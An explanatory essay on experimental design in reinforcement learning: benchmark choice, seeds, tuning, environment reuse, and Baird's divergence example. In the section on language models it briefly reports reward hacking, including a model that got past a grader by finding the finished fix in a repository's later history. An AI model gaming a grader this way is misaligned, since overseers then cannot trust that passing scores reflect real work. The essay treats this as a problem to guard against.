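# Empirical design in reinforcement learning research: choosing benchmark environments and reporting comparisons

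## What an experiment in reinforcement learning measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated robot, a maze or a collection of mathematics problems. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a single number, along with the next observation. The agent is not told which action would have been right. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward.

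Reinforcement learning advances largely by experiment. To test a new learning method, researchers train some agents with it and others with an older method in the same environment, then compare the scores. These comparisons can mislead in ways a newcomer would not guess. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) is a long guide to the pitfalls, and its first example is a maze.

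### One agent in a maze

The agent starts every attempt from the same place and has to reach a goal region. Each action shifts it by a fixed distance plus a little noise, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal pays a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step pays 0. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Here each reward counts for a little less the later it comes, by a discount factor γ per step. For an episode of $T$ steps,

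$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T .$$

In the maze γ is 0.99 and only the last reward differs from zero, so the return is $0.99^{T-1}$ and shrinks as the route gets longer. Without the discount an episode of 1,000 steps would score the same as one of 100. The best policy reaches the goal in 15 steps, for which Patterson and colleagues give a return of 0.86. (They count one discount per step; the formula, read literally, gives 0.87. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

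The learning method is Expected Sarsa, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a little way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted average value of the actions it might take next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

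The step size α, 0.1 in this experiment, sets how far the estimate moves. Since the agent can stand anywhere on a continuous floor, it computes its estimates from eight overlapping grids instead of storing one number per location. It learns a weight for each cell and action, and its estimate for an action is the sum of that action's weights in the cells it is standing in. The agent acts at random with probability 0.2, so that it keeps exploring, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

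Patterson and colleagues gave one such agent 30,000 steps and plotted, at every step, the return of the current episode. A plot of performance against experience is called a learning curve. This one begins just below 0.2 because the agent happened on the goal in under 200 steps. It then stays at zero for a stretch because the next episode took so long that the discount wiped out nearly all of its return. By the end it fluctuates between 0.84 and 0.86, which corresponds to routes of 15 to 17 steps. The average height of the whole curve, which they call the return rate, is 0.827. It is lower than the final return because it includes the time before the agent had learned a short route.

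The horizontal axis counts steps, and counting episodes instead can change how agents compare. Suppose one agent spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze and building a model of it, while another reaches the goal after 100 steps. On a plot by episode, the first agent may look near-optimal from its second episode onwards and so seem to learn much faster, but on a plot by steps the gap may almost disappear.

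Episodes can also end because time runs out. The open-source library Gymnasium, which gives environments a common programming interface, distinguishes termination, when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, from truncation, when a time limit cuts the episode off. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a car race. If the last lap terminates the episode, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a second later, because nothing after the finish affects its return. If the lap limit only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued. The algorithm therefore has to treat the value of the final state as zero after a termination and estimate it after a truncation, and code that confuses the two changes what the agent learns.

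### Rats, subspecies and luck

A single run of Expected Sarsa gives a reader some evidence about one agent but little about the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues explain the difference with laboratory rats. An agent is like an individual rat in a maze. An algorithm is a procedure that produces agents, setting how they start out and how they learn. Most algorithms have hyperparameters, such as the step size or the shape of a neural network, that the researcher chooses beforehand. An algorithm is fully specified once all of these are chosen, and it is then like a subspecies, such as the common lab rat *Rattus norvegicus domestica*. An algorithm with some hyperparameters still open is more like a whole species. An experiment that runs Expected Sarsa only with a step size of 0.1 and one random move in five therefore tests a single subspecies, while the claim "Expected Sarsa solves the maze"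 is about the species.

Agents differ, as individuals of a subspecies do, because of both nature and nurture. A neural network usually begins with random weights, so two agents differ before either has observed anything. They then have different experiences, because the environment may contain chance events and the agents choose different actions. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and therefore what it learns, so a small early difference can grow. In the maze, exploratory moves and the noise in each step are enough to put the best and worst learning curves of 30 Expected Sarsa agents far apart.

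All of this chance comes from a random-number generator, and the researcher sets its starting point, called the seed. The same seed repeats a run almost exactly, while a new seed produces a new agent. The experiment therefore studies a distribution of performance, and each run is one draw from it. Animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that still do badly after several retries, and they can point to genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Nobody has comparable knowledge about artificial agents, so a run that went wrong normally belongs in the results.

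### Why there is no ready-made test set

In supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, researchers routinely guard against misleading results by choosing hyperparameters on one portion of the data and reporting accuracy on another that the model has never seen. Online reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to divide, because the agent generates its own data as it goes. The experiment evaluates the learning process itself as it runs, so there is no earlier training phase to separate from the test. Researchers commonly try many hyperparameter settings in an environment and report the best score from that same environment, which in supervised learning would count as tuning on the test set.

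The nearest substitute is to tune on some environments and test on others. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tuned their methods on five Atari games and tested them on fifty others, drawn at random from a list of games their software could run. DISCO, a method that tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the unseen ones. Patterson and colleagues suggest going further with a form of cross-validation, in which each environment in a set is left out of tuning in turn. This only makes sense for researchers interested in a class of environments, and Patterson and colleagues concede that little is known about how to choose which ones to tune on.

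### The standard environments

A few collections of environments recur in the literature. The smallest is classic control, a set of four simple physics problems, of which Mountain Car and Cartpole are the best known. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gather speed, and the agent usually loses one point per step until the car gets out of the valley. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Towers and colleagues recommend the set for quick checks of a new implementation, except that agents without a deliberate way of exploring often fail at Mountain Car.

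The Arcade Learning Environment runs games written for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among the 18 inputs that the joystick and its button allow. The reward is usually the change in the game's score, and the episode ends with the game or after a preset number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues chose games because they are varied and interesting, and because independent companies wrote them, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit a method. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the same reasons. Bellemare and colleagues also scored agents differently from the maze experiment, training them for 5,000 episodes and then testing them for 500 more with learning switched off. A higher return does not always mean better play. In Tennis and two other games, a policy of doing nothing beat every learning agent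 of 2012, because a player who never really plays loses no points.

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine. In the locomotion tasks that run on it, an agent makes a simulated body hop, walk or run by applying forces at its joints. Researchers use two main versions of these tasks. One came through OpenAI Gym, the library from which Gymnasium descends, and includes Half Cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. Scores on the Gym tasks fall on different scales, which makes performance across the whole set hard to express, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) points out. The other version is the DeepMind Control Suite. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), Tassa, Doron and colleagues kept the reward at each step between 0 and 1 in all benchmark tasks and fixed the episode at 1,000 steps, so every return falls between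 0 and 1,000. In their running task, the reward is proportional to forward speed up to 10 metres per second, so a return of 700 corresponds to an average speed of roughly 7 metres per second.

Tassa and colleagues also note that a designer can easily write a task that is impossible, or one that an agent can solve by a trick, such as exploiting an instability in the simulated physics. They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised it until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it as intended. Tasks that no agent solved went into a separate set. Part of the main set no longer challenges newer algorithms. For example, *V-Simba* (2026), which tests control from camera images, uses 18 tasks of medium and high difficulty and leaves out the easy ones.

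Meta-World consists of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object and placing it. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe its two uses. In the sets MT10 and MT50, a single agent learns 10 or 50 tasks at once and is evaluated on the same tasks. In ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then must adapt to five new ones, which makes Meta-World one of the few suites with a built-in test set. The agent learns from a detailed reward, but researchers report the share of attempts that succeed. The suite has had two sets of reward functions, and results from one are not comparable with results from the other.

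### Language models as agents

Reinforcement learning on language models uses the same loop. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain define a task as a prompt together with a grader, which may be an automatic test or a second model that applies a list of criteria. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reinforce whatever worked. The environment here is the set of actions the model can take and the setting in which they take effect. For a programming task, it could be a code repository with a bug, where the model edits files and the grader runs the tests. Most mathematics problems need no environment in this sense, because the model uses no tools.

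*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that uses a fixed checking function instead of a learned judge. The function gives a set positive reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. In terms of the maze, the prompt is the starting position, the words of the response are the actions, and the return is the single score at the end.

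The experiments in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) follow this pattern. At each training step the model, one of two Qwen models, receives 16 mathematics prompts and writes eight responses to each. The checker looks for an answer in the last 300 characters of a response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The experiments used three seeds and measured progress on 1,000 problems randomly removed from the training data. A held-out set is possible again because there are thousands of prompts, rather than a single maze. Since the held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems, they can show how well training worked on that kind of problem, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds.

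The natural baseline for a language model is the model before training. An untrained maze agent has no skill at its task, but a language model may already solve many of the problems, so a high score after training can mostly reflect what it could do before. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested several small models that had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the gains were within the range of scores the original model got when only the evaluation seed changed. This seed controls the model's random choice of words, not its training, so the same trained model can score differently from one evaluation to the next. With 30 problems, each extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning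 produced larger gains in models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the size of a gain depends on the starting model.

Graders, like game scores, are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the job. Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at companies that build or use such tasks, who consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as their top quality criterion. In one example, a model found the finished repair by searching the repository's later history.

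### The choices behind a comparison

Suppose a researcher now alters Expected Sarsa and wants to show that the new version learns faster. Success in the maze is evidence about finding one goal from one starting point, and about little else. Older scores are comparable only if the maze has the same reward and time limit as before. The original Expected Sarsa is an obvious baseline, and an agent that moves at random would show how much of the score is possible without learning.

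Tuning is harder for readers to see. If the researcher tries twenty step sizes for the new version and keeps 0.1 for the old, part of any difference comes from the extra tuning. The number of runs determines whether the result describes the algorithm or one lucky run. Finally, the result depends on the summary statistic. The single run in the maze scores about 0.85 at the end of its learning curve, but 0.827 averaged over the whole curve. An algorithm that learns quickly but settles on a mediocre route can win on the average and lose on the final score.

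## Why researchers reuse the environments of earlier papers

The researcher who altered Expected Sarsa now has to choose an environment to test it in. A new maze would take an afternoon to write, yet most researchers pick Mountain Car, some Atari games or the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, because earlier papers on similar methods used them. They have good reasons, though each holds only under certain conditions. The habit also has drawbacks, but these affect mostly the field as a whole, so individual researchers don't have much reason to change it.

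### What a newcomer gains from a known environment

Patterson and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks as points of reference. Many people have trained agents in Mountain Car, so a newcomer knows roughly what a sound method scores there. A much worse score suggests a bug or a weakness in the new method, whereas in an unfamiliar environment it might only mean that the task is hard. Sarsa(λ), a close relative of the maze agent's algorithm, finds a good policy in Mountain Car within a dozen or so episodes when it uses the same kind of overlapping grids. DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, replaces the grids with a neural network. It learns far more slowly there, settles on a worse policy, and is sensitive to how often it refreshes the frozen copy of the network from which it computes its learning targets. Mountain Car dates from 1990 and is no longer considered hard, but it still exposes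 faults in DQN, an algorithm that became famous for playing Atari games. For this purpose, a new method needs only an acceptable score, even if other methods do better.

Reusing environments also makes the comparison with a baseline fairer. Researchers know their own method better than its rivals and spend longer tuning it, an advantage that Patterson and colleagues call designer bias. They recommend relying on the tuning done by the rival's authors. For example, a researcher who wants to improve on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous control tasks such as Half Cheetah, should pick an environment where its authors reported good results. Those authors presumably worked hard to get the results, so their designer bias gives the researcher a well-tuned baseline.

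Reusing an earlier paper's environment gives a researcher a well-tuned baseline only if they also reuse its hyperparameters, because SAC tuned for Half Cheetah will probably do badly in Mountain Car. Even then, this applies only to the algorithm the paper introduced. The SAC paper also reported scores for an older algorithm, DDPG, on Half Cheetah. Patterson and colleagues re-examined that comparison and concluded that the paper had understated DDPG's performance, so anyone who copies the old DDPG score is using a weak baseline.

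Researchers sometimes reuse an earlier paper's environments so that they can compare their method with earlier ones. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) presents an agent with memory, but it includes tests on three MuJoCo tasks that require no memory, in order to compare the agent with the Decision Transformer, an earlier method that learns from recorded behaviour. It takes the scores of its two main rivals directly from their papers, which used the same tasks, data and evaluation protocol. This saves computation and is fair to those two rivals. The score for a third method, CQL, comes from a paper promoting one of the other two, so CQL may not have been tuned by anyone with an interest in its success. The three tasks suit the comparison, but the results don't test the paper's main claim, which is about memory.

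### Environments that somebody else made

Castro (2025) adds in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that reviewers come from different parts of the field and can only criticise an experiment properly if they know the environment. He suspects this is partly why Atari remains one of the most used benchmarks. More researchers are familiar with video games than with steering stratospheric balloons, a real application of reinforcement learning.

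Familiar environments may be less familiar than they seem. Castro's own experiments show that DQN's Atari scores shift a good deal with settings that most players would never think about, such as whether losing one life ends the episode. Popular software libraries use different defaults for this setting, so a reviewer who knows Breakout as a game may not know which version a paper used.

Researchers also reuse environments because someone else designed them. Someone who invents both a method and its test can easily build a test that favors the method, without meaning to. The Atari games came from outside the field, but Castro thinks many recent suites lack this protection because researchers developed them specifically for reinforcement learning.

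Reusing an earlier paper's environment is at best a partial protection against tailoring the environment to the method, because researchers have also adapted old environments to suit the methods they were using. The OpenAI Gym version of Mountain Car cuts off every episode after 200 steps, which Patterson and colleagues say was done to improve the performance of neural-network learners. The DQN team clipped every Atari reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one set of hyperparameters would work across games, but this also means that the agent receives the same reward whether the game awards 1 point or 1,000.

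Researchers can also choose among existing tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked seven methods that learn from recorded data on each of 46 Atari games and nine DeepMind Control Suite tasks. It compared each task's ranking with the one from the combined score, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged about 0.49 on Atari and 0.54 on the Control Suite. At 0.49, ignoring ties, roughly one pair of methods in four is in opposite order in the two rankings. A researcher who picks games after seeing the scores therefore has many ways to make a method come out best, even though somebody else wrote every game. Dehghani and colleagues think this happens more readily in reinforcement learning than in computer vision or language processing, because authors have more freedom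 to choose their own tasks.

Reusing an environment also saves work. Researchers who introduce a new environment have to justify it, check that it is sound, and re-tune every baseline in it, whereas most of this is already done for an old one. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) designed *OpenAI Gym* to be as convenient as possible, and reduced the programming work too by putting many environments behind one interface and adding a website where people could share and compare results.

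When researchers do not reuse each other's environments, hardly any two of their results are comparable. *Escape Room* (2018) surveys 42 AAAI papers, published over about a decade, on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents learn sub-skills and combine them. Forty-four environments appeared in only one paper each. Most of the environments had no public source code, and many had been used only to evaluate their creators' algorithms.

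### Atari, from challenge problem to saturated benchmark

An environment that researchers now use as a point of reference may have started as a problem nobody could solve. Patterson and colleagues call this early stage a challenge problem and apply different standards to it, treating the experiment as a demonstration. It can be enough to show that an agent does something no agent did before, with simple baselines or none.

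Results on Atari games improved quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that, after weak results in 2012, DQN learned seven games from the screen image in 2013, and that the 2015 version covered more games and used a frozen copy of the network to stabilise learning. The 2015 paper also set the usual terms of comparison. Agents trained for 200 million screen frames, about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second (Castro prints "38 hours", evidently a slip), and researchers rescaled their scores against a human's.

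Patterson and colleagues describe the next stage as a confusing interim. Algorithms had improved from abysmal to mediocre, and no one yet understood how to do well, but researchers had begun to treat the games as a leaderboard where each new method had to beat a growing list of older ones. Rainbow (2018) reached the top by combining several improvements to DQN. Dehghani and colleagues argue that entering an established leaderboard is very different from entering a new one. The leading methods have accumulated years of specialised tricks, and newcomers copy their code and hyperparameters to keep up. Some of these tricks have little to do with the ideas that researchers present as their contributions. Castro recalls a 2021 study that significantly improved DQN just by replacing its optimiser, the routine that turns errors into weight updates, with a newer one.

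When gains got hard to find, researchers changed the benchmark. In 2020 a group introduced a version that limits the agent to 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play, to reward fast learning. By 2023 an agent had passed the human score on that version too. The human score in most Atari comparisons comes from one games tester whom the DQN team employed. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argued that this sets the bar too low, and that agents still had at least four open challenges when measured against human world records.

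Dehghani and colleagues see the same pattern in other fields. A benchmark matures, interest fades, some researchers keep working for the last hundredth of a percent, and then someone publishes a harder variant. Whether Atari is saturated depends on the measure, and for some games on which measure one thinks matters. But Castro describes a general sense among researchers that the suite has become uninteresting because improvements are so hard to show.

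### What reviewers ask for

Researchers choose environments partly to satisfy reviewers. Dehghani and colleagues write that any machine-learning researcher will eventually get a review complaining that their method was not tested on a certain dataset or is not the best on another. Over time, this pushes researchers towards safe choices. The group looked up papers with more than 500 citations that propose improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding datasets, although alternatives existed. Seven of the eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, a format that favours Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A reviewer who insisted on GLUE would therefore have favoured Transformers, probably without noticing.

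Patterson and colleagues complain of the same gatekeeping in reinforcement learning, and add that reviewers tend to dismiss results from simple environments as too easy. Those are often the environments people understand best, so a poor score in them is the easiest to interpret.

Reviewers' requests for results on common benchmarks encourage more such requests. An author who expects to be asked for Atari results includes them, which gives the next author one more set of scores to match. The added scores also make the benchmark more useful for comparison, so the next reviewer's request is more reasonable. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular paper reuses an environment because it is informative or because its authors feared rejection.

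### What usage counts can and cannot show

Several groups have counted how often researchers use each environment or dataset. The clearest figures for reinforcement learning cover only cooperative multi-agent learning, in which several agents learn to work as a team. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) covers 75 papers and 29 environments. A set of combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II appears in 37 of the papers, and a group of simple particle worlds appears in 33. These two account for 46.9% and 20.3% of all the evaluation data, or about two-thirds together.

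A much larger study provides limited evidence on why researchers reuse environments. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed 2,183 publications from 2013 onwards to trace how environments have changed, from physical control and video games towards language, code and web tasks. They kept papers that introduce or evaluate environments and excluded most papers with words like "algorithm" or "Q-learning" in the title. They also required a minimum number of citations, from 8 for recent papers to 80 for the oldest. The study therefore shows which environments are available, but largely leaves out papers that use them to test new methods. Luo and colleagues say in their introduction that researchers often choose environments for popularity over suitability, but their data do not test this claim.

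For machine learning in general, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used a public catalogue that links papers to datasets. They sorted about 26,700 papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and measured how unevenly the papers on each task spread their attention. For this they borrowed the Gini coefficient from research on income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of times papers use dataset $i$, out of $n$ datasets with average use $\bar{x}$, then

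$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

which they multiplied by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task stood at 0.60. With four datasets and forty uses, a split of 28, 4, 4 and 4 gives exactly that value. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. More than half of all uses went to datasets from just twelve institutions.

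They also found that in more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets used had been created for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Researchers were creating new datasets but mostly not using them, so a shortage of alternatives cannot be the main reason that use is concentrated on a few datasets.

We can learn little about researchers' motives by counting the papers that use an environment. Papers would cluster on Atari whether researchers wanted to have well-understood scores, save time, or placate a reviewer. Koch and colleagues themselves give respectable reasons for concentrating on a few benchmarks. A community has to use a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and some data are too expensive or too private for most groups to collect.

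Where researchers state their reasons for choosing environments, those reasons are better evidence. *Cliff Diving* (2022), which maps how an agent's return changes as its parameters change, covers all the classic control and MuJoCo tasks in Gym because they are widely used. Its 12 Atari games represent different kinds of reward. Popularity is the right criterion for a study of the field's own benchmarks. But *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker and Hussing, 2024) argues that researchers seldom justify their benchmarks and lack a shared vocabulary for doing so. Researchers also write their explanations knowing that reviewers will read them. A more direct test of whether reviewers enforce the use of familiar environments would be to count requests for particular environments in the reviews that some conferences publish. Neither Dehghani's group nor Patterson's did this. They write from long experience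 of the review process, which deserves some weight but doesn't show how often a reviewer's demand decides which environments a paper uses.

### What the habit costs

When a whole field tests on the same few tasks, its methods can overfit those tasks. In supervised learning, this risk can be quantified. If a test set has $N$ examples and everyone can see the scores of earlier models, someone who exploits that feedback can raise the test score of the $i$-th model by something on the order of $\sqrt{i/N}$ with no real improvement. For the hundredth model on a test set of 10,000 examples, that could be around ten percentage points. Dehghani and colleagues report that researchers who collected fresh test sets for popular image benchmarks, or who analysed competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, found less overfitting than the theory allows, and often no significant amount.

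That is only mildly reassuring for reinforcement learning. An Atari agent can play Pong as many times as it likes, but the standard suite has only about sixty games. Castro notes that researchers now commonly tune and report on the same games, a practice that would have hidden DISCO's weakness on unseen ones. Patterson and colleagues cite a case involving many research groups, whose work on exploration concentrated for years on a handful of Atari games with very rare rewards. Elaborate methods that reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations did well on these games. In 2020 a group tested such methods on the whole suite and found that simple random exploration, much like the maze agent's, did better overall.

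If a paper must raise a score to count, it is also harder to get credit for explaining why an algorithm fails or for proposing a new approach that nobody has had time to tune. Patterson and colleagues borrow a comparison from the operations researcher John Hooker, who in 1995 imagined structural engineers learning their trade only from contests between finished bridges. Each bridge would contain everything its designer knew, so nobody could tell which part had made the difference. Castro makes the same complaint about his own field. The evidence here is again testimony, and no one has measured how many explanatory papers go unwritten or rejected. Still, the incentive he describes is easy to recognise in a field that summarises its progress in leaderboards.

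### Whether to keep Atari

Castro thinks Atari is still a good choice for understanding how algorithms behave. He argues that a saturated benchmark loses its value only for showing off higher scores, and that hardly anyone wanted a superhuman video-game player anyway. The Atari games are varied, outsiders wrote them, and researchers can extend the suite. They have already added random repetition of the agent's actions, analogue joystick control, hidden parts of the screen, games for several players and a miniature version that trains with a fraction of the compute. Castro wants researchers to compare algorithms game by game and look for what the games with gains have in common. For example, whether DQN or Rainbow scores higher can depend on the subset of games.

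Castro has a stake in this because he helped write both the analogue-joystick version and a widely used Atari library. The surprising effects of small settings that he cites show that researchers can still learn from Atari, but they also weaken his claim that reviewers understand it well. He responds to the objection that language models have made video games irrelevant by arguing that those models grew out of decades of research that was not aimed at producing them. That is a fair argument for keeping research broad, but it gives no particular reason to keep Atari.

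Other researchers want new tasks. As early as 2020, *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* mentioned researchers who thought the field was ready for harder benchmarks, and pointed out that Atari tests perception and hand-eye coordination better than planning. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) object mainly that benchmarks cover too few subjects. Most benchmarks for testing whether agents generalise consist of games or robots, and after a decade of work on these it is unclear whether the progress carries over to other areas. They offer 6,000 simulated buildings, from single houses to medium-sized offices, in which the agent runs the heating and ventilation. The number of controls ranges from 2 in a house to 36 in an office, so a method cannot succeed in every building by fitting one layout.

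The disagreement is about what carries over to new problems. Castro expects explanations to transfer even when scores do not, while Taboga and colleagues want to measure transfer directly by training on some buildings and testing on others. Nobody has yet shown that insights from Atari transfer more reliably than gains in score, though results with the exploration methods suggest that gains alone are a poor guide to transfer.

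Patterson and colleagues suggest that the field stop competing on a challenge problem sooner than it usually does, and keep using the problem, like Mountain Car, to check that a new method is not obviously broken. Taboga and colleagues had to provide the points of comparison for their building environment themselves. They kept the standard Gymnasium interface, wrote a controller modelled on those in real buildings, and divide each agent's return by that controller's. They also trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, on some of the test buildings. For now, researchers who test a new method on these buildings have little else to compare it with.

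## Deciding what the experiment is meant to show

Suppose the researcher who altered Expected Sarsa wants to report that the new version "works better". That could mean it solves a maze no earlier agent could solve, it outscores the old version on a set of standard tasks, or one particular change in the update makes it find the goal sooner. Each claim needs a different experiment, so the researcher should choose the claim before choosing the environment.

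### Three aims

A demonstration shows that something is possible. It suits a challenge problem, where no known algorithm does well. Patterson and colleagues give the backgammon program TD-Gammon (1995) as an example from the years when large experiments came with modest claims. One successful run is enough to show that an agent built in a particular way accomplished a task, but not that the algorithm succeeds reliably or which of its parts made the difference. Patterson and colleagues regard demonstrations as useful exploratory science and object only when people confuse them with studies of how an algorithm behaves.

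Benchmarking ranks algorithms by their scores. It suits benchmark environments, where people already know what a good score is, and it requires several of them, along with well-tuned competing algorithms and many runs. It can show that one algorithm, with the settings used, scored higher than another on the tasks tested. It can't show why, because competing algorithms usually differ in many ways at once.

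Scientific testing tries to find out how or why an algorithm behaves as it does. The term comes from Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, which gives the example of programs that search for true-or-false values for a set of variables that make every formula in a list true. Such a program picks a variable, tries one value and then the other, and simplifies what remains. The rule for picking the variable seemed to matter a great deal. To find out why some rules work better, Hooker and a colleague compared plain programs that were identical except for this rule. They tested two explanations, that good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, and that good rules lead to simpler subproblems. They built a mathematical model of each, and the experiments contradicted the first model's predictions and agreed with the second's. Because the programs were not the fastest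 available, the study would not have counted as a contribution by the usual standards.

In reinforcement learning, this aim often calls for a diagnostic environment, a small one that isolates a single property. Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with an environment so simple that the researcher is highly confident of the outcome. To test memory, for example, they suggest a small grid where the agent must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. Such an experiment can identify a cause under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show whether the same cause operates in a large environment.

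### What researchers actually do

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) counted the kinds of experiment used in reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found 188 papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title or keywords, and 144 remained after they removed those whose main contribution was theoretical. Of these, 131 (91%) compared the performance of at least two methods, and 51 (35%) contained at least one experiment designed to show how an algorithm works. Ablations, which change or remove parts of a method to see how the score changes, appeared in 73 papers, and qualitative examples appeared in 49. The counts add up to more than 144 because many papers used several kinds of experiment.

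The 91% figure is more reliable than the 35%. Jordan and colleagues count hyperparameter experiments as ablations in the survey, but elsewhere they give a hyperparameter sensitivity test as an example of scientific testing. Counting some of the ablations as scientific tests would give a higher share. A paper also needed only one small experiment to be among the 51. The survey covers one conference, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a later year. Still, the imbalance is large, and pressure from reviewers probably explains part of it.

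### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published a seven-state environment in 1995 to show that temporal-difference learning can diverge, meaning its estimates grow without limit. Temporal-difference methods, which include Expected Sarsa, learn partly from their own estimates, so an error in one state can cause errors in others.

In the usual textbook version, the agent has two actions. The "solid" action always leads to the seventh state, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the other six at random. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is zero. The agent estimates the values of a policy that always chooses solid, but it learns while following a policy that chooses solid only one time in seven. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning. To correct for the mismatch, the algorithm multiplies updates after a solid action by seven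 and ignores updates after a dashed one.

The agent stores eight weights instead of seven separate values. Its estimate for each of the first six states is $2w_i + w_8$, where $w_i$ belongs to that state alone, and its estimate for the seventh is $w_7 + 2w_8$. Setting every weight to zero would make all seven estimates exactly right.

A little arithmetic shows why learning goes wrong. Suppose the estimate for the seventh state is far too high and the other six all lag behind it by the same amount. An update in one of the six adds some amount $2e$ to that state's own weight and $e$ to the shared weight $w_8$. After one update in each, the shared weight has risen by $6e$, and each of the six estimates has risen by

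$$2(2e) + 6e = 10e .$$

The estimate for the seventh state has meanwhile risen by $2(6e) = 12e$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the other six states has risen by $11.88e$, which is more than their own estimates have risen. Updates in the seventh state do push the shared weight down, but the error there is only 1% of the estimate, and the agent is in that state only one time in seven. If the agent followed the solid policy, it would stay in the seventh state, and those small corrections would bring the estimate there down to zero.

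One such example is enough to refute the claim that temporal-difference learning is always stable. It can't show how often divergence happens in practice.

### An unexpected cure

Patterson and colleagues call Baird's example an ideal diagnostic environment because the experimenter should be quite sure of the outcome. But the outcome changes if the algorithm uses a target network, a frozen or slowly moving copy of its weights like the one in DQN. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) showed that a simple form of Q-learning diverged in the example but converged with a target network.

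The same arithmetic suggests why. While the copy is frozen, every state has the same fixed target, 0.99 times the copy's estimate for the seventh state. Eight weights can match seven numbers exactly, so given enough time all seven estimates settle at that target. Each refresh of the copy then shrinks the target by another 1%, so it approaches zero.

Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*. It requires a long enough interval between refreshes of the target network, more weights than distinct data points, and a further condition on the features. Spare weights alone did not prevent divergence in Baird's example, and a target network alone is not always enough either. In their own two-state environment, which has a single weight, some mixtures of data leave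 that weight stuck at its starting value, with or without a target network. The target network therefore prevents divergence in Baird's example partly because of a detail of the environment, its eighth weight, and a researcher could easily have taken this stability for a general property of target networks.

Theory now supports one of these remedies, target networks, although Patterson and colleagues wrote that no theory suggests any of them should help. Zhang and colleagues had already proved convergence for a modified algorithm that penalises large weights and limits how far the target network can move. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023), Fellows, Smith and Whiteson proved convergence under what they call mild conditions, given a well-tuned refresh interval, though Che and colleagues object that some data distributions violate those conditions. *Target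 Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that the algorithm is stable with sufficiently long refresh intervals whenever a certain idealised version of it is stable.

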